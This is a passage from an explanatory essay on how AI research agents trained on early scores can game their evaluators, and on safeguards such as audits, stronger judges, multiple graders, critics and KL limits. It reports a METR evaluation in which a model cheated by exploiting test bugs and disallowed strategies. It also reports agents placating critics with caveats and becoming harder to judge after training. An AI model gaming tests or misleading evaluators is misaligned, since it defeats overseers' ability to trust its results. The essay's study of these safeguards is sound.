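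An evaluation by METR (2026) shows how much the treatment of such behaviour can matter. In June, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task didn't allow. It detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software.

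| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. If developers had used the most lenient scoring as a reward, they would have trained the model to cheat more.

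The evaluation doesn't show that earlier training caused the cheating, and METR thinks the wording of the tasks can also affect how often it happens. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### Holding back results for an audit

Some safeguards belong in the reward itself, such as the checks against gaming that Hu and colleagues built into TEV, or MONA's rule that an action gets no credit for later rewards. Developers can combine these with safeguards that apply to any early score.

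The simplest check is an audit, in which the developers set aside some full-scale results, never train on them, and use them to test whether proposals with higher early scores do better at full scale. In the medical example, only criteria outside the reward revealed the decline. The audit should include some proposals that reviewers disliked, because otherwise the developers can't discover good ideas their reviewers reject.

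Audits are limited by how few results they produce. If the developers audit 13 of the year's 52 runs and the agent's success rate is still 5%, there is a 51% chance that all 13 will fail. Validation losses give more information than counts of successes and failures. But comparing 13 proposals from the trained agent with 13 from the original agent uses half of the year's runs, and the average losses must still differ by about 0.8 standard deviations to be distinguishable from chance. An audit is also no longer an independent check if the developers keep adjusting the training until the agent passes.

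A stronger judge can provide a quicker audit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, a constant bias in either judge can't explain the divergence, but a bias that grows as the agent's writing changes could. The paper also cautions that the stronger judge's scores aren't ground truth. Developers can use such a divergence as a reason to pause and run a full-scale test.

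### Adding graders and critics

Using several graders helps when they make different mistakes. In the earlier calculation, one grader with a standard deviation of 2 for appearance selects a proposal with a quality of 1.12. Averaging four such graders raises this to 1.77 if their errors are independent. If the graders share half of their error variance, averaging four raises it to only 1.34, and adding more graders cannot raise it above 1.45.

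Graders from the same model family are likely to share errors. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge related to the training judge detected the decline but understated it. Different model families may also share weaknesses, since their developers use similar data and methods. It may help more to give graders different evidence, such as showing one the proposal and another only the pilot's data.

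A critic that writes objections, rather than predicting returns, can also help a human reviewer by pointing out specific flaws. If it points out an unfair baseline, for example, the reviewer can check that claim without having to find the problem first. Falck and colleagues gave Faraday's judge access to the agent's code and enough computing power to rerun it, so the judge could test some claims instead of relying on the written account. They also hid the rubric from the agent.

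However, an agent may not fix a flaw that the critic finds. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that, in the six-day study, reviews by AI models raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers, which can make a paper look more careful without improving the research. Developers who reward an agent for satisfying the critic also give it a reason to write whatever the critic accepts. Wen and colleagues note that most methods for helping human evaluators, including critique and debate, haven't been tested on subtle, misleading errors.

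Developers can also improve the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the rubric keeps changing. This makes it harder for the agent to specialise in a few criteria, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Over-optimization usually starts only after some real improvement, so developers can stop training early. They can also subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the original policy. Both methods reduce the number of unfamiliar proposals that the evaluator has to judge.

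In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't produce a higher true score at any given distance from the original policy, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also point out that distance is an imperfect measure of risk, because a small change in the right place can alter behaviour substantially and a large one may not affect quality.

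Choosing the limit is harder, because the developers can't tell where true quality peaks without full-scale results. Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for setting the limit from the amount of feedback, but they tested it on chatbot answers with a model in place of human judges. A strict limit may also prevent the agent from learning to propose unusual experiments, which could include the best ones.

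In the eight-week example, the developers could make ten updates from early ratings and then wait for full-scale results before continuing. This would cut the number of uncorrected updates from 56 to ten but give up most of the speed that made early ratings attractive.

### Is judging research easier than doing it?

Most of these safeguards rely on the idea that judging research is easier than doing it. This is often true of individual steps. A reviewer can notice that an experiment lacks a fair baseline without being able to design a better experiment, and software can check a formal proof that took years to find.

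An agent can write a proposal in an afternoon, but finding out whether its forecast is right can take eight weeks. Si and colleagues point out that ideas from language models often look convincing but prove ineffective when researchers carry them out. Suppose the correlation between a proposal's score and its true quality is 0.2. The highest-scoring of 100 proposals would then be expected to be only 0.5 standard deviations better than the average proposal, compared with 2.5 if the scores were perfect.

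The six-day study is weaker support for the claim than it seems, because the experts who easily rejected both papers had spent months working on the same questions. Their judgement came partly from having done that research, so it doesn't show that someone without their experience could have judged the papers as well.

An agent's work can also become harder to judge during training. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators misjudged 31.3% of programs before training and 45.7% afterwards. The flaws in that experiment make the size of the change unreliable, but developers who test an evaluator only once could miss such a change. A reviewer who predicted results well for the original agent's proposals may do much worse after the agent has trained for months on that reviewer's ratings.
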